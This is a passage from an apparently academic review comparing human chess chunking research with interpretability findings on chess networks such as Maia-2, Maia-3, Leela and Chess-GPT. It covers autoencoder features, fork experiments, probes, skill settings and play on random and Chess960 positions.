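Harsher penalties on weak activations should make this fusing of properties worse. Karvonen and colleagues introduced one, p-annealing, in which the penalty on each feature's strength f gradually changes from f to f⁰·² during training. By the end, the total penalty in the example is 2 for the two separate features and about 1.07 for the dedicated one. In practice, though, p-annealing improved coverage over the standard method, so it can't simply have fused more properties together.

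The Othello results are a stronger reason for caution. That network was trained on random games, yet its features show the same gap between coverage and reconstruction. Neighbouring discs are correlated even in random games, because a capture flips a whole line. Correlations in the data therefore appear to be enough to produce features for combinations, even when no one played with a purpose.

The number of features counted in a network also depends on the researchers' settings. Chase and Simon reasoned that a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must hold them in about five chunks. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues used transcoders in which 30 features are active on each square, or 1,920 across the board in each layer of Leela. But they fixed the number at 30 before training, so it doesn't measure how many units Leela uses.

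Researchers sometimes also select for familiar concepts. Jiao and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on Maia-2 and kept the one whose features best matched 93 labelled properties, 64 of them locations of pieces. This is sensible for adjusting known concepts, which they did to improve Maia-2's low-skill moves. But it makes the resulting 16,384 features poor evidence that Maia-2 divides positions in a human way, because they would have rejected an autoencoder whose features matched those properties less well.

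### What the Maia-3 features respond to

Monroe and colleagues trained their transcoder on the fourth and fifth of Maia-3's eight layers, using an earlier saved version of the network. The transcoder models the step in each layer that processes squares one at a time, after attention has brought in information from elsewhere on the board. Each activation therefore belongs to one square but can depend on pieces far away.

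They report many features for tactical patterns among the 8,192. They also annotated the first 20 features from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. The published descriptions cover 38 of the 40. Six are marked as not interpretable, two describe pins, and none describes a fork. This is consistent with the claim that fork features exist, since a sample of 38 would include none about one time in seven even if they made up 5 percent of the list.

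About 15 of the 38 descriptions involve a relation between two or more pieces. One feature responds to an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends. Another responds to a square deep in enemy territory that two rooks, or a rook and a queen, both attack. The second feature resembles a pattern in Chase and Simon's data, where pieces attacking the same king often belonged to one chunk that did not include the king.

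On the whole, however, the features differ from the master's chunks in content. The master's chunks were mostly formations such as pawn chains and castled kings, whereas the Maia-3 descriptions mostly concern what a piece attacks, who controls a square or where something could move. Only a few, such as a pawn near the enemy king's shelter, come close to describing a formation. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, because the master had to remember where the pieces were, while Maia-3 has to score moves. A fairer comparison would use the chunks that players form while choosing a move, but those are much harder to measure.

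The descriptions also rest on the positions where each feature was most active, and a feature can look more consistent there than it is in general. In Karvonen's example, a bishop was almost certain to be on g4 only when the feature was strongly active. Lin and colleagues tested their descriptions of Leela's features more strictly by writing a rule for each one and measuring precision and recall. A feature for the player's own pawns scored 100 percent on both. One for checks that lose the player a rook or queen had a precision of 71.5 percent but a recall of only 11.6 percent, meaning it was inactive for most of the checks that fit its description.

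Lin and colleagues attribute low recall mainly to the splitting of broad features into narrower ones. Three chess players rated a selection of the features for consistency, giving the transcoder's features an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for single units of the network. The features are clearly easier to describe than the raw activations, but this doesn't establish that the network learned any one of them as a whole.

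### One unit or a sum of parts

To show that the network represents a combination of pieces as a unit, researchers would have to find that its response to the combination is more than the sum of its responses to the individual pieces. Litman looked for this with knight forks in a series of posts that ends with *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* (2026). The network was the smallest main version of Maia-3, with five million weights, at a high skill setting.

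Litman collected 500 positions from Lichess in which a knight could attack the king and queen at once, without capturing anything or being captured in reply. In one of them, Black's knight jumps from e4 to f2 and attacks White's king on h1 and queen on d3. Litman used a method called the logit lens to find where in the network such a move begins to score well. The method takes the activations partway through the network and feeds them directly into the final step that scores moves. If the knight move already scores well, the activations at that point contain enough information to favour it.

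For about 92 percent of the forks, the score first passed a threshold of 2.5 after the attention step of the sixth layer, which Litman, numbering from zero, calls layer 5. Only 18 percent of second-best moves first passed the threshold at the same point, so the jump wasn't just something that happens there for all good moves.

Litman then altered the positions to separate the two attacks, either deleting the queen so that the knight move only gave check or moving the king so that the knight move only attacked the queen.

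| Knight's move attacks | Share first passing the threshold at that point |
|---|---|
| King and queen | about 92% |
| King only | about 70% |
| Queen only | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |

Most of the effect comes from the check, and the attack on the queen adds to it. For a stricter test, Litman compared the scores of the same move in all four versions:

I = s(both) − s(king only) − s(queen only) + s(neither).

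If the network adds a fixed amount for each attack, I is zero. For example, if the score is −1 when neither piece is attacked, 3 when only the king is and 1 when only the queen is, adding both increases to −1 gives 5 for the fork. If the fork scored 8 instead, I would be 3, and something in the network would be responding to the combination itself.

The interaction term I stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. Litman concludes that the fork is mostly a sum of its parts. This seems right for the middle layers, where the score jumps, but an interaction of 1.5 multiplies the odds of playing the fork by about 4.5, so the last layer may well add something for the combination. The logit lens also detects only information already in the form of a move score. It would miss a fork feature in another form, and Litman didn't have access to the Maia-3 transcoder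 to look for one. Deleting a queen also changes the material balance, which may affect the scores for reasons unrelated to the fork.

One of the eight attention heads in the sixth layer of this version linked the knight's square to its landing square especially strongly. In the example, it gave 23.8 percent of its weight to f2, compared with the 1.6 percent that an even spread over 64 squares would give. Removing this head lowered the fork's score by nearly three points on average, which cuts its odds by a factor of more than 15. Removing any other head in the layer changed the score by at most 0.14. Without the head, the fork was no longer the network's first choice in 62 out of 100 positions.

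The head evidently deals with knight moves. Litman's third post shows that it is not the fork detector it had appeared to be. When a pawn instead of a knight forked the king and queen, removing the head changed the average score by only 0.10, and in the opposite direction. The head raises the scores of knight moves that make real threats and lowers those of pointless ones. Removing it raised the scores of bad knight moves by 0.78 when they attacked nothing and by 0.27 when they attacked something.

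Litman calls the head a "knight move auditor" and compares it to masters' quick rejection of weak moves. The comparison is loose, and the choice of examples accounts for some of the pattern. Litman defined good moves as the network's first choices, and bad moves as those it ranked low and gave a probability of at most 2 percent. Any component that contributes to the scores will tend to have raised the moves ranked first and lowered those ranked low. But this selection effect can't explain why the head distinguishes between empty and real threats, or why pawn forks don't depend on the head.

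The fork results therefore give little support to the idea that the network's features behave like chunks. A chunk's detector should respond much less when one essential piece is missing, but most of the effect remained with the check alone. A fork is a hard test, though, because players' chunks are mostly standing formations, and a master may not see a fork as one unit either, even if recognition feels sudden. Repeating the four-way comparison with a castled king, its pawns and a knight on f3 would be closer to the experiments on memory. It would also show whether the small Maia-3 is typical and whether the answer changes at lower skill settings, since Litman found in other work that higher settings rely more on later layers.

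### The same pattern on another square

Players' poorer recall of mirrored boards suggests that their chunks are tied to squares. How far a network can do the same depends partly on its design. A convolutional layer, as in AlphaZero or the original Maia, computes

y(r, c) = Σ w(i, j) · x(r + i, c + j),

where r and c are the rank and file of a square and the sum runs over the square and its neighbours. The weights w don't depend on r or c. A detector for a king behind three pawns therefore responds in the same way on g1 and b1, unless something else tells it where it is. The edge of the board helps with this, and Leela's input still contains a constant number that its designers originally added so that convolutional networks could find the edge. Later layers can combine such clues, so a convolutional network can learn patterns tied to squares, but sharing patterns across the board is easier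 for it.

Maia-3 also uses the same weights for every square in its square-by-square step. But its geometric attention bias has a separate number for each pair of squares, so f3 and c3 can receive different information. Monroe and colleagues call the tables of these numbers templates, although they are unrelated to the templates in players' memory. The tables describe links between squares and contain no pieces or slots.

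Maia-3 has features of both kinds. One responds to any square from which the player's knight could give check. Another responds in the opening to b3, b6, f3 or f6 when no pawn supports the square. The squares in the second description match the pattern in players' recall surprisingly well. The description still fits if the board is flipped from top to bottom, which exchanges b3 with b6 and f3 with f6. Flipping it from left to right turns b3 into g3 and f3 into c3, which the description doesn't include. But the match rests on one description of one feature, based on the feature's strongest examples.

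Chess-GPT also treats a position and its top-to-bottom flip alike. Karvonen and colleagues found a feature that responds to a knight on e2 when Black is to move and on e7 when White is to move. In both cases the knight is the opponent's and stands one square in front of the opponent's back rank. Maia-3 has this symmetry built in because it receives the board from the point of view of the side to move, but Chess-GPT had to learn it from the text. The symmetry needn't come from human games, though, since the Othello network learned to distinguish "mine" from "yours" on random games.

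Other features in Chess-GPT don't depend on location, including one that detects a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The same is true of many features in Leela, which learned from self-play. One Leela feature marks the squares that the player's bishop can reach, with a precision of 98.7 percent and a recall of 85.8 percent. Nobody has reported whether the cases that low-recall features miss are on particular squares.

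Researchers could easily test directly whether features are tied to particular squares by flipping thousands of positions from left to right, as Gobet and Simon did, and measuring how much of each feature's activation remains on the mirrored squares. If features for common formations lost much of their activation in Maia-3 but not in a self-play network with the same design, their dependence on particular squares would probably come from human games.

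### Familiar patterns and the moves they suggest

Chunks also reflect a player's own experience. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes a study by Bilalić and colleagues of players who specialise in particular openings. The players recalled positions from their own openings much better than other positions. They also solved problems better in their own openings, by about one standard deviation in skill, and a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening performed like a master.

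Some Maia-3 features look like products of experience. One responds to a good square for a knight on the queen's side of the board in positions from the Queen's Gambit, a common opening. It combines a familiar structure with a move, as chunking theory predicts. But Monroe and colleagues trained the transcoder on human games too. A transcoder learns features for whatever is common in its own training positions, so it might find this one even in a network trained without human games. Lin and colleagues used Lichess positions to find Leela's features, so those features may look more human than ones found using positions from Leela's own games.

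To help separate the effects of the network's training data from those of the transcoder's, researchers could train transcoders on the same positions for an imitation network and a self-play network. They could also compare formations that are equally common in those positions but differ in how often they appeared in each network's training.

The evidence that features affect moves is stronger, at least in Leela. Lin and colleagues studied a position in which White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela, playing without search, gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent. One feature marks what the enemy rook defends along its rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the move's probability fell to 9.3 percent.

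The same position also shows why a feature may be too small a unit. White's bishop on d3 supports the attack on h7, and three features in different layers carry this information. Blocking the link from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the probability of the checkmate only to 23.4 percent. Counting features overestimates the number of units if a network spreads one fact over several features, and underestimates it if features are fused.

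Chunking theory would gain more specific support if Maia-3 had a feature whose removal made the model less likely to play a stereotyped checkmate and more likely to play a shorter one. This would parallel players' preference for the stereotyped mate over the shorter one. Nobody appears to have looked for such a feature.

### What a slot would look like

In a network, the core of a template could be a feature that responds to the structure of an opening and stays active whether one bishop is on e3, f4 or g5. A slot would be a group of activations that records which of those squares the bishop is on. This group would count as part of the template only if it worked differently when the core was absent. Otherwise it would just be a record of the bishop's position, which every network needs.

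The default value is the most distinctive part and the hardest to test. Maia-3 always receives the whole board, so researchers would have to hide part of it. Suppose that in some structure the bishop is on e3 in 60 percent of games, g5 in 30 percent and f4 in 10 percent. Researchers could replace the early activations for all three squares with averages from many positions. If the network has a default, its later activations should resemble those for a bishop on e3, and the move scores should change accordingly. This resemblance should disappear when the same squares are hidden in an unrelated structure.

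A probe is not enough for this test, because a probe without evidence will tend to output the most common answer whether or not the network has filled anything in. It would be more convincing to copy the network's supposed default into its representation of a normal position and check whether it plays as if the bishop were on e3.

Existing feature lists can't show whether the networks use slots, because the sparsity penalty used to train autoencoders favors one feature for a whole arrangement over a core feature plus a separate feature for the bishop's square. An autoencoder may therefore learn three narrow patterns where the network has a core and a slot. None of the studies of Chess-GPT, the Maia networks or Leela described here has tested for slots or defaults.

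### Players and networks compared

| Property | Evidence from players | Evidence from networks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pieces in one unit | Players place related pieces in quick succession | Chess-GPT has features for combinations of pieces, and some Maia-3 features depend on two or three pieces | Partly supported, but autoencoders can create such features themselves |
| Tied to squares | Left-to-right flips cost about a fifth of recall | Maia-3 has some features for particular squares and others that apply anywhere | Mixed, and mirrored boards are untested |
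| Built by exposure | Novices' chunks grow with practice, and specialists do better in their own openings | One Maia-3 feature responds to Queen's Gambit structures | Untested, because the transcoder also learned from human games |
| Recognised as a whole | Masters recall most of a position after one second | In the small Maia-3, a knight fork is mostly the sum of a check and an attack on the queen | Evidence against for one tactic, and untested for standing formations |
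| Linked to moves | Players choose a familiar checkmate over a shorter one | Changing features in Leela changes its choice of move | Supported for moves in general, untested for stereotyped moves |
| Fillable slots | Players remember several boards at once, and interruptions do little harm | None | Untested |

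## Random and unfamiliar positions

If skill rests on stored patterns, it should weaken where those patterns are missing. Players' recall fits this prediction, collapsing on random boards and dropping by about a fifth on mirrored ones. With networks, researchers have mostly measured how well they play unfamiliar positions rather than how well they recall them. The closest human evidence on such play comes from players who know some openings much better than others.

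### Specialists outside their openings

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, found that opening specialists lose about one standard deviation of skill in both recall and problem solving outside their own openings. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* puts one standard deviation at 200 Elo points.

The players had different specialties, so a position that was unfamiliar to some was familiar to others. The loss on unfamiliar positions therefore probably doesn't come from those positions being harder in themselves. Missing chunks may not be the only cause, though. Specialists also know the usual moves and plans of their openings, and they may have chosen openings that suited them.

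The players also looked further ahead along fewer lines in their own openings, and considered more lines to a shallower depth elsewhere. Maia-3 doesn't search, so it can't adapt in this way.

### Chess-GPT after twenty random moves

Karvonen had Chess-GPT play 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish from the normal starting position and 5,000 that began with 20 random moves. The table gives its scores, counting a draw as half a win. In the other rows, Karvonen added a "skill vector" to the network's activations or subtracted it from them. This vector is the average activation in 2,000 games by strong players minus the average in 2,000 games by weak ones.

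| Start of the game | Skill vector | 16-layer network | 8-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 69.6% | 49.6% |
| Normal | Added | 72.3% | 54.8% |
| Normal | Subtracted | 11.9% | 5.5% |
| 20 random moves | None | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| 20 random moves | Added | 43.2% | 31.3% |
| 20 random moves | Subtracted | 5.9% | 3.6% |

A score s against a fixed opponent corresponds to a rating difference of

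D = 400 log₁₀(s/(1 − s)).

The larger network fell by more than 420 points, from about 144 above its opponent to 279 below. That is about twice what specialists lose outside their openings, but the specialists' unfamiliar positions were still ordinary chess, full of formations they knew. Random moves can also leave one side far ahead. If this helped the network and its opponent equally often, it would pull the network's score towards 50 percent, so it can't explain a score of 16.7 percent.

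One possible explanation is that Chess-GPT had learned only the surface patterns of normal games. Another, proposed by Karvonen, is that the network may be able to find better moves but give them a low probability, because it is trained to predict the next character of a game record, not to win. People who open with 20 senseless moves are probably beginners, so the best prediction is that they will keep playing badly.

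Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified the players as weak in 99.4 percent of them. This is weak evidence by itself, because the probe had only two possible outputs and was trained on ordinary games, so its output on such unusual games may not mean much.

The skill vector provides better evidence. Adding it raised the larger network's score by more than 26 points after random moves, but by less than three in normal games. If the vector simply improved the network's play, it should have helped about as much in both. Karvonen suggests that normal games left little room for improvement because the players in the training data, whose ratings averaged 1690, were already stronger than the network. Subtracting the vector in normal games did about as much damage as the random moves did.

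The vector restored half of the larger network's lost score and slightly less than half of the smaller one's. Karvonen says in a blog post on the experiment, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, that it is hard to tell why the rest was not recovered. The network may generalise poorly to such games, or a better intervention might recover more. The method is crude, since a vector that is too small has no effect and one that is too large makes the network output random characters.

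The drop in Chess-GPT's score therefore isn't a reliable measure of missing patterns. A person trying to win has no reason to play worse because the earlier moves were bad. Maia-3 would allow a cleaner test because researchers can set both players' ratings directly. They could use the version without move history, keep the ratings at 2000 and compare its play on ordinary and random boards. A bizarre position might still suggest weak players, but that clue should affect the network's play much less.

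### Networks with no reason to play down

A network trained on a chess engine's evaluations learns to judge positions as the engine does, no matter who reached them, so it gains nothing by imitating weak players. It still plays worse from unfamiliar positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested their smallest network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns in the same way for both sides. Against other programs on Lichess, the network was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz and 1539 in Chess960. The two ratings come from different sets of games, so the 515-point difference is only a rough measure of the loss.

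Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's choice of move. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it scored 61 percent in ordinary chess and 36 percent in Chess960. On Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish searches the same way in both games, while people rely on patterns and memorised openings and so, like the network, play worse in Chess960.

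That would be a real similarity between people and networks, but the ratings are poor evidence for it because the network faced different mixes of opponents in ordinary chess and Chess960. Its opponents were people in 14 percent of the ordinary games and 57 percent of the Chess960 games, and their average rating, counting all opponents, was 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Chess960. A better test would have the same people play the network at both games.

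The network's first moves in Chess960 look more like a habit carried over from familiar positions. In 72 percent of the 959 shuffled starting positions, it advanced the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares. Stockfish did so in 28 percent and spread its choices much more widely. The network's behavior resembles that of the players who preferred a stereotyped checkmate to a shorter one. But the network learned its habit from an engine's choices, so such a habit can develop without imitating human moves.

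Leela, which learned by self-play, also plays worse in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave it two seconds per move on three kinds of board. On well-known opening positions, its moves lost an average of 3.9 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) by Stockfish's estimate. This rose to about 18 after ten random moves by each side and to 53.7 on boards with randomly scattered pieces. Judging by the study's figures, a random legal move appears to lose roughly five times as much on scattered boards as in the opening. Leela's average loss grew almost fourteenfold, so this difference probably explains only part of the increase.

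All three kinds of training therefore lead to some loss of performance in unfamiliar positions. To show that imitation networks depend on human patterns in particular, researchers would have to find that their performance drops more than that of a self-play network of similar strength, after correcting for playing down.

Researchers could better measure the loss in performance on unfamiliar positions by training two networks of the same design on human games from different openings, then testing each on positions from both sets. Every position would be familiar to one network and unfamiliar to the other, so differences in difficulty between the sets would cancel out. The positions would also come from real games between players of known strength, so they would not lead either network to imitate weaker players.

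### Knowing the rules on strange boards

Mészáros and colleagues tested their network on boards with two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights. It chose a legal move on 90.2 percent of them but Stockfish's first choice on only 2 percent. The network had evidently learned how pieces move in a way that applied to boards unlike any in its training, but its ability to choose good moves didn't carry over.

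General language models also seem to break the rules more often on unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, made no illegal moves on familiar opening positions when allowed to reason at moderate length, but made them on about 12 percent of boards with scattered pieces. They contrast this with a study by Reingold and Sheridan, in which replacing the usual piece symbols with letters slowed experts and novices down, but both groups still detected checks with error rates below 1 percent.

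But the side to move was also in check on 54 percent of the scattered boards, compared with 0.4 percent of the opening positions. GPT-5 made illegal moves 21.9 percent of the time when it was in check and 0.9 percent of the time when it wasn't. Most of its trouble was with answering checks, which would also be a weakness on ordinary boards. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions, so the comparison with human players is indirect.

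### Chess concepts on shuffled boards

A network might play worse in Chess960 because it no longer represents the relevant concepts, or because it represents them but can't use them effectively. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tries to distinguish these explanations using 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each of six strategic concepts. Experts rated above 2200 labelled the positions. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary positions and tested them on both ordinary and Chess960 positions.

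They report that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. In their detailed results, however, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the six concepts and three kinds of probe, with an average of 7.6. Only four of the 18 declines exceeded ten points. The ordinary linear probe, for example, fell from 79.6 to 67.9 percent for knight outposts but only from 70.6 to 69.2 percent for control of the centre. With 240 test positions, chance alone could shift an accuracy of about 70 percent by nearly six points in either direction.

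The drop may also come from the probe. If most outposts in the ordinary positions are on d5 or e5 and occur with a few common pawn structures, a probe can score well by detecting those structures. It would then do worse in Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games.

Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes on Chess960 positions alone, and for several concepts these did even worse than the probes trained on ordinary chess. They suggest that such positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that these probes had fewer than 200 training positions, compared with about 1,200 for the ordinary-chess probes. Training both sets on equal numbers of positions would help distinguish the two explanations. The network, built by Ruoss and colleagues, was taught by a chess engine, so the results are weak evidence about what a network learns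 by imitating people.

### Why these are not memory tests

Chase and Simon's recall experiments with random boards tested how much of a board fits into a player's limited memory. Chess-GPT's scores and Lomasov and colleagues' probes measure something different. Networks such as Maia-3 have no comparable memory limit, so they could retain a random position perfectly and still choose a poor move.

Playing strength and recall also don't always vary together in people, as Holding and Reynolds's experiment showed. We therefore can't use a fall in a network's strength to predict how its recall would change, or a probe's accuracy to predict how many pieces the network would retain if it had to forget some.

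### A matched memory test

To compare networks with players directly, researchers would have to impose a memory limit on the network and ask it to rebuild the board. They could freeze the network, compress the activations z from one layer into a short code h, and train a decoder to recover the piece on each square from h alone:

h = round(σ(Az + a)), loss = −Σᵢ ln pᵢ.

Here σ is the function used in linear probes, so each entry of h is 0 or 1. The sum runs over the 64 squares, and pᵢ is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct contents of square i. Training adjusts A, a and the decoder on positions from human games, but leaves the chess network unchanged.

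The numbers must be rounded because even a short list of unrounded numbers can store a lot of information. Pálsson and Björnsson rebuilt boards almost perfectly from 32 unrounded numbers. *DeepChess* (2017) also compressed positions, from 773 numbers to 600 and then to 400, but it did so to learn to compare positions, not to test recall.

A code of 40 zeros and ones holds at most 40 bits. The 1936 position has 28 pieces, including six pawns on each side and six pairs of identical pieces. Ignoring the rules about where pieces may stand, the number of ways to scatter them is

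64!/(36! × 6!² × 2⁶) ≈ 2¹³³.

Specifying one of these random arrangements takes about 133 bits, so a 40-bit code must lose most of the information. The same code could keep much more of the information in a game position, because the decoder could learn, for instance, that a white king on g1 usually has pawns on f2, g2 and h2.

Researchers could choose the length of the code so that the network recalled 92 percent of the pieces in new game positions, as the masters did in Gobet and Simon's replication. They could then test the network on random and mirrored boards without further adjustment. A human-like system should recall about 19 percent of the pieces on random boards and lose about a fifth of its recall on mirrored ones. They could match a shorter code to class A players in the same way.

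Results may also depend on how researchers randomise the boards. Shuffling the pieces of a real position breaks up its formations but keeps the usual number of each kind of piece. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters had 36 players recall boards randomised in several ways. Testing networks on the same boards would show which regularities players and networks each rely on.

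Overall scores would not show whether players and networks get the same pieces right, since a master and a network could each rebuild 20 of 25 pieces and miss a different five. For each piece, researchers should therefore record the share of players who placed it correctly and the share of networks, trained from different random starts, that did, and then correlate the two. Some pieces, such as a white pawn on h2, are easy for any system, so the analysis should first subtract what one could predict from how often each piece stands on each square. The correlation between two halves of the players would show how much agreement to expect at best. The decoder should also be able to leave a square undecided, since players often omit a piece instead of guessing.

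The main difficulty is that the decoder learns from game positions, so it will reconstruct them better than random boards even if the chess network contributes nothing. For comparison, researchers would have to repeat the procedure with the raw board, an untrained network, and a self-play network of the same design.

Nobody appears to have run this test on a neural network. The closest study is Gobet and Simon's comparison of players with CHREST on game, distorted and random boards, but CHREST builds chunks by design, so the study couldn't show whether a system would develop them by learning to predict moves. If an imitation network missed the same pieces as people more often than a self-play network did, the human games would be the likely cause. If the raw board matched people just as well, a small memory adapted to ordinary positions would be enough for human-like recall, without any knowledge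 of how to choose a move.

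## What changes between weak and strong play

Players remember more of a position as they improve. According to chunking theory, this is because weaker players have not yet stored the patterns that stronger players recognise. A network that imitates a weak player might also lack those patterns, or it might represent everything it represents when imitating a master but still choose a worse move.

A player can make a mistake because they lack the relevant knowledge or because they have it but don't use it. Suppose two beginners each lose a rook to a knight fork. One has never learned what a fork is, while the other can spot forks in a puzzle book but didn't look for one during the game.

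Researchers use probes to test whether a network represents a piece of knowledge, which Jiao and colleagues call "knowledge encoding". They intervene on the activations to test whether that knowledge affects the network's output, which Jiao and colleagues call "knowledge externalization".

### Signs that concepts get clearer with skill

When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they looked for differences in knowledge across its skill settings and reported probe results for four concepts. Two were Stockfish scores, which became easier to read from the model as the skill setting rose. One was the overall evaluation of a middlegame position, and the other was the part of the evaluation that gives White's pieces bonuses and penalties. Whether the player to move has both bishops and whether that player can capture the opponent's queen were about equally readable at every setting. This pattern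 seems natural, since judging a position takes more skill than counting bishops, which requires only knowing the rules.

The probes read Maia-2's activations just before and just after the attention layers where the players' ratings enter. Results from before those layers can't vary with the rating, because the network hasn't received it yet. After those layers, the probes recovered Stockfish's scores less accurately, which Tang and colleagues think may be an adjustment for human imperfection. If so, Maia-2 first computes something close to Stockfish's evaluation at every rating, and part of it then becomes less accessible. That would differ from a human beginner, who presumably never works out such an evaluation.

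*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also found that many concepts were easier to read from networks that imitate stronger players. Together, the two studies suggest that networks imitating weak players have less chess knowledge, as weak players themselves do according to chunking theory.

### Positions where a higher setting fixes a blunder

In most positions, Maia-2's top move doesn't depend on the skill setting. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's own rating changed the top move at most 22 percent of the time, and changing the opponent's rating did so at most 6 percent of the time. Jiao and colleagues focused on positions where the setting matters a great deal.

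The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, giving both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions where the network's first choice was an inferior move at low settings, then switched to the best move and remained the best move at every higher setting. In about half of these, 1.15 million, the first choice at the lowest setting was a blunder. The researchers used only this half and set aside a fifth of it for testing.

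The 172 concepts they probed for are all yes-or-no facts about the current board. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, 64 for each side. Others concern forks, pins, king safety and control of open files. The concepts are relevant to the weak setting's mistakes. In 93.6 percent of the positions, its move failed to deal with at least one concept that the strong setting's move dealt with.

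For each concept and setting, Jiao and colleagues trained one linear probe after each of Maia-2's two attention blocks. They used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions, so guessing would score 50 percent. Average accuracy was 96.0 percent after the first block and 95.9 percent after the second. Across the 11 settings, the standard deviation of a concept's accuracy averaged only 0.57 percentage points.

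Training a separate probe for each setting could hide a difference, because the network might hold the same information in a different form at each one. Jiao and colleagues therefore also applied each probe, without retraining, to activations from the other settings. Average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. When probes trained at the highest setting were applied at the lowest, their error rate rose from about 4 to 7 percent, so the setting changes the form of the information only slightly.

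The next experiment tested whether the activations at low settings could support better moves. Maia-2's last step turns its final 1,024 activations, z, into a score for every move:

s = Wz + b.

Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's last step, W and b, which makes up 8.2 percent of its weights. They retrained it separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, using the best move as the right answer at every skill setting. On new positions, accuracy in the lowest band of settings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. When they trained the last step only on activations from the highest setting, accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0 percent. The retrained step could therefore find good moves from low-skill activations without having been trained on them.

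They also tried to improve the moves without changing any weights. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that best matched each concept, then multiplied the activity of up to 20 of these by a factor between 2 and 20. This raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for randomly chosen features. Probes trained before the intervention still detected the concepts about as well, with an average change of 0.86 points.

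| Skill setting | Unchanged network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Last step retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The first column exaggerates how much the setting matters in ordinary play. The unchanged network scores zero at the lowest setting because the researchers chose positions where it blunders at that setting. The 14.4 percent comes from the next setting up, which is in the same band.

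Jiao and colleagues conclude that the skill setting mainly changes how Maia-2 uses the information it encodes about these concepts. Litman's results for Maia-3 are compatible with this, since at higher skill settings the model relies more on deeper attention heads, while one early head contributes about as much as it does at lower settings.

### Why the three findings can all be right

The two studies of Maia-2 disagree less than they seem to. The list of 172 concepts includes the bishop pair and the capture of the queen, and both studies found that probes could read these equally well at every skill setting. The two Stockfish scores that became easier to read at higher skill settings are not on the list. Both studies probed activations after the ratings had entered the model, so probe location can't explain much of the difference.

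How well a probe can recover Stockfish's evaluation from Maia-2 may depend on the skill setting, because Maia-2 also has to predict who will win. An extra pawn matters less in a game between beginners, since either player may soon lose a queen. At a low setting, the most useful evaluation therefore differs from Stockfish's, and a probe for Stockfish's score should do worse even if the network has lost no information about the pieces. Researchers could check this by probing for the components of the score at each setting. If probes recovered the components equally well at every setting but recovered the total less well at low ones, the network would be weighting the same components differently.

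The study of human-like engines also differs if each skill level had its own network, as in the original Maia series. Training only on weak players' games does little to make a network compute something that only strong players act on. A network that serves every level has to compute it for the high skill settings, and its weights stay the same when someone lowers the setting. Knowledge could therefore grow with skill across separate networks but stay constant within a shared one.

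Comparisons between separate networks are also noisier. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the best move rose steadily with rating in only about 1 percent of positions for the nine separate Maia networks, compared with about 27 percent for Maia-2, a single network that takes player ratings as input. A steady trend in probe accuracy across several networks is therefore much better evidence than a difference between two.

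Maia-2's design makes a flat result especially likely. Its convolutional layers process the board before the ratings enter, so they compute the same thing for a beginner and a master. Each later block adds its output to the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so much of what the convolutional layers extract can pass through to the points where Jiao and colleagues placed their probes. Probing the output of the convolutional layers too would show how much of the 96 percent was already there. Maia-3 would be a harder test because it receives the ratings at its first layer.

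The concepts may also be too easy. A probe that is already right 96 percent of the time can gain only four points, so it can't show much improvement in how well the network represents a concept. One remedy would be to test pairs of similar-looking positions, such as two in which a piece has two attackers but either two defenders or one. Another would be to measure how many examples a probe needs to reach a given accuracy, which can differ between settings even when the final accuracy is the same.

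A network can also misjudge a feature that probes can detect. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network without positions in which only one side had a pair of knights. The retrained network overvalued the second knight, but probes could still identify positions with that imbalance about as well as before. Probe accuracy did fall for the bishop pair. Unchanged probe accuracy therefore rules out some losses of knowledge, but not all.

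### Whether retraining reveals a link or builds one

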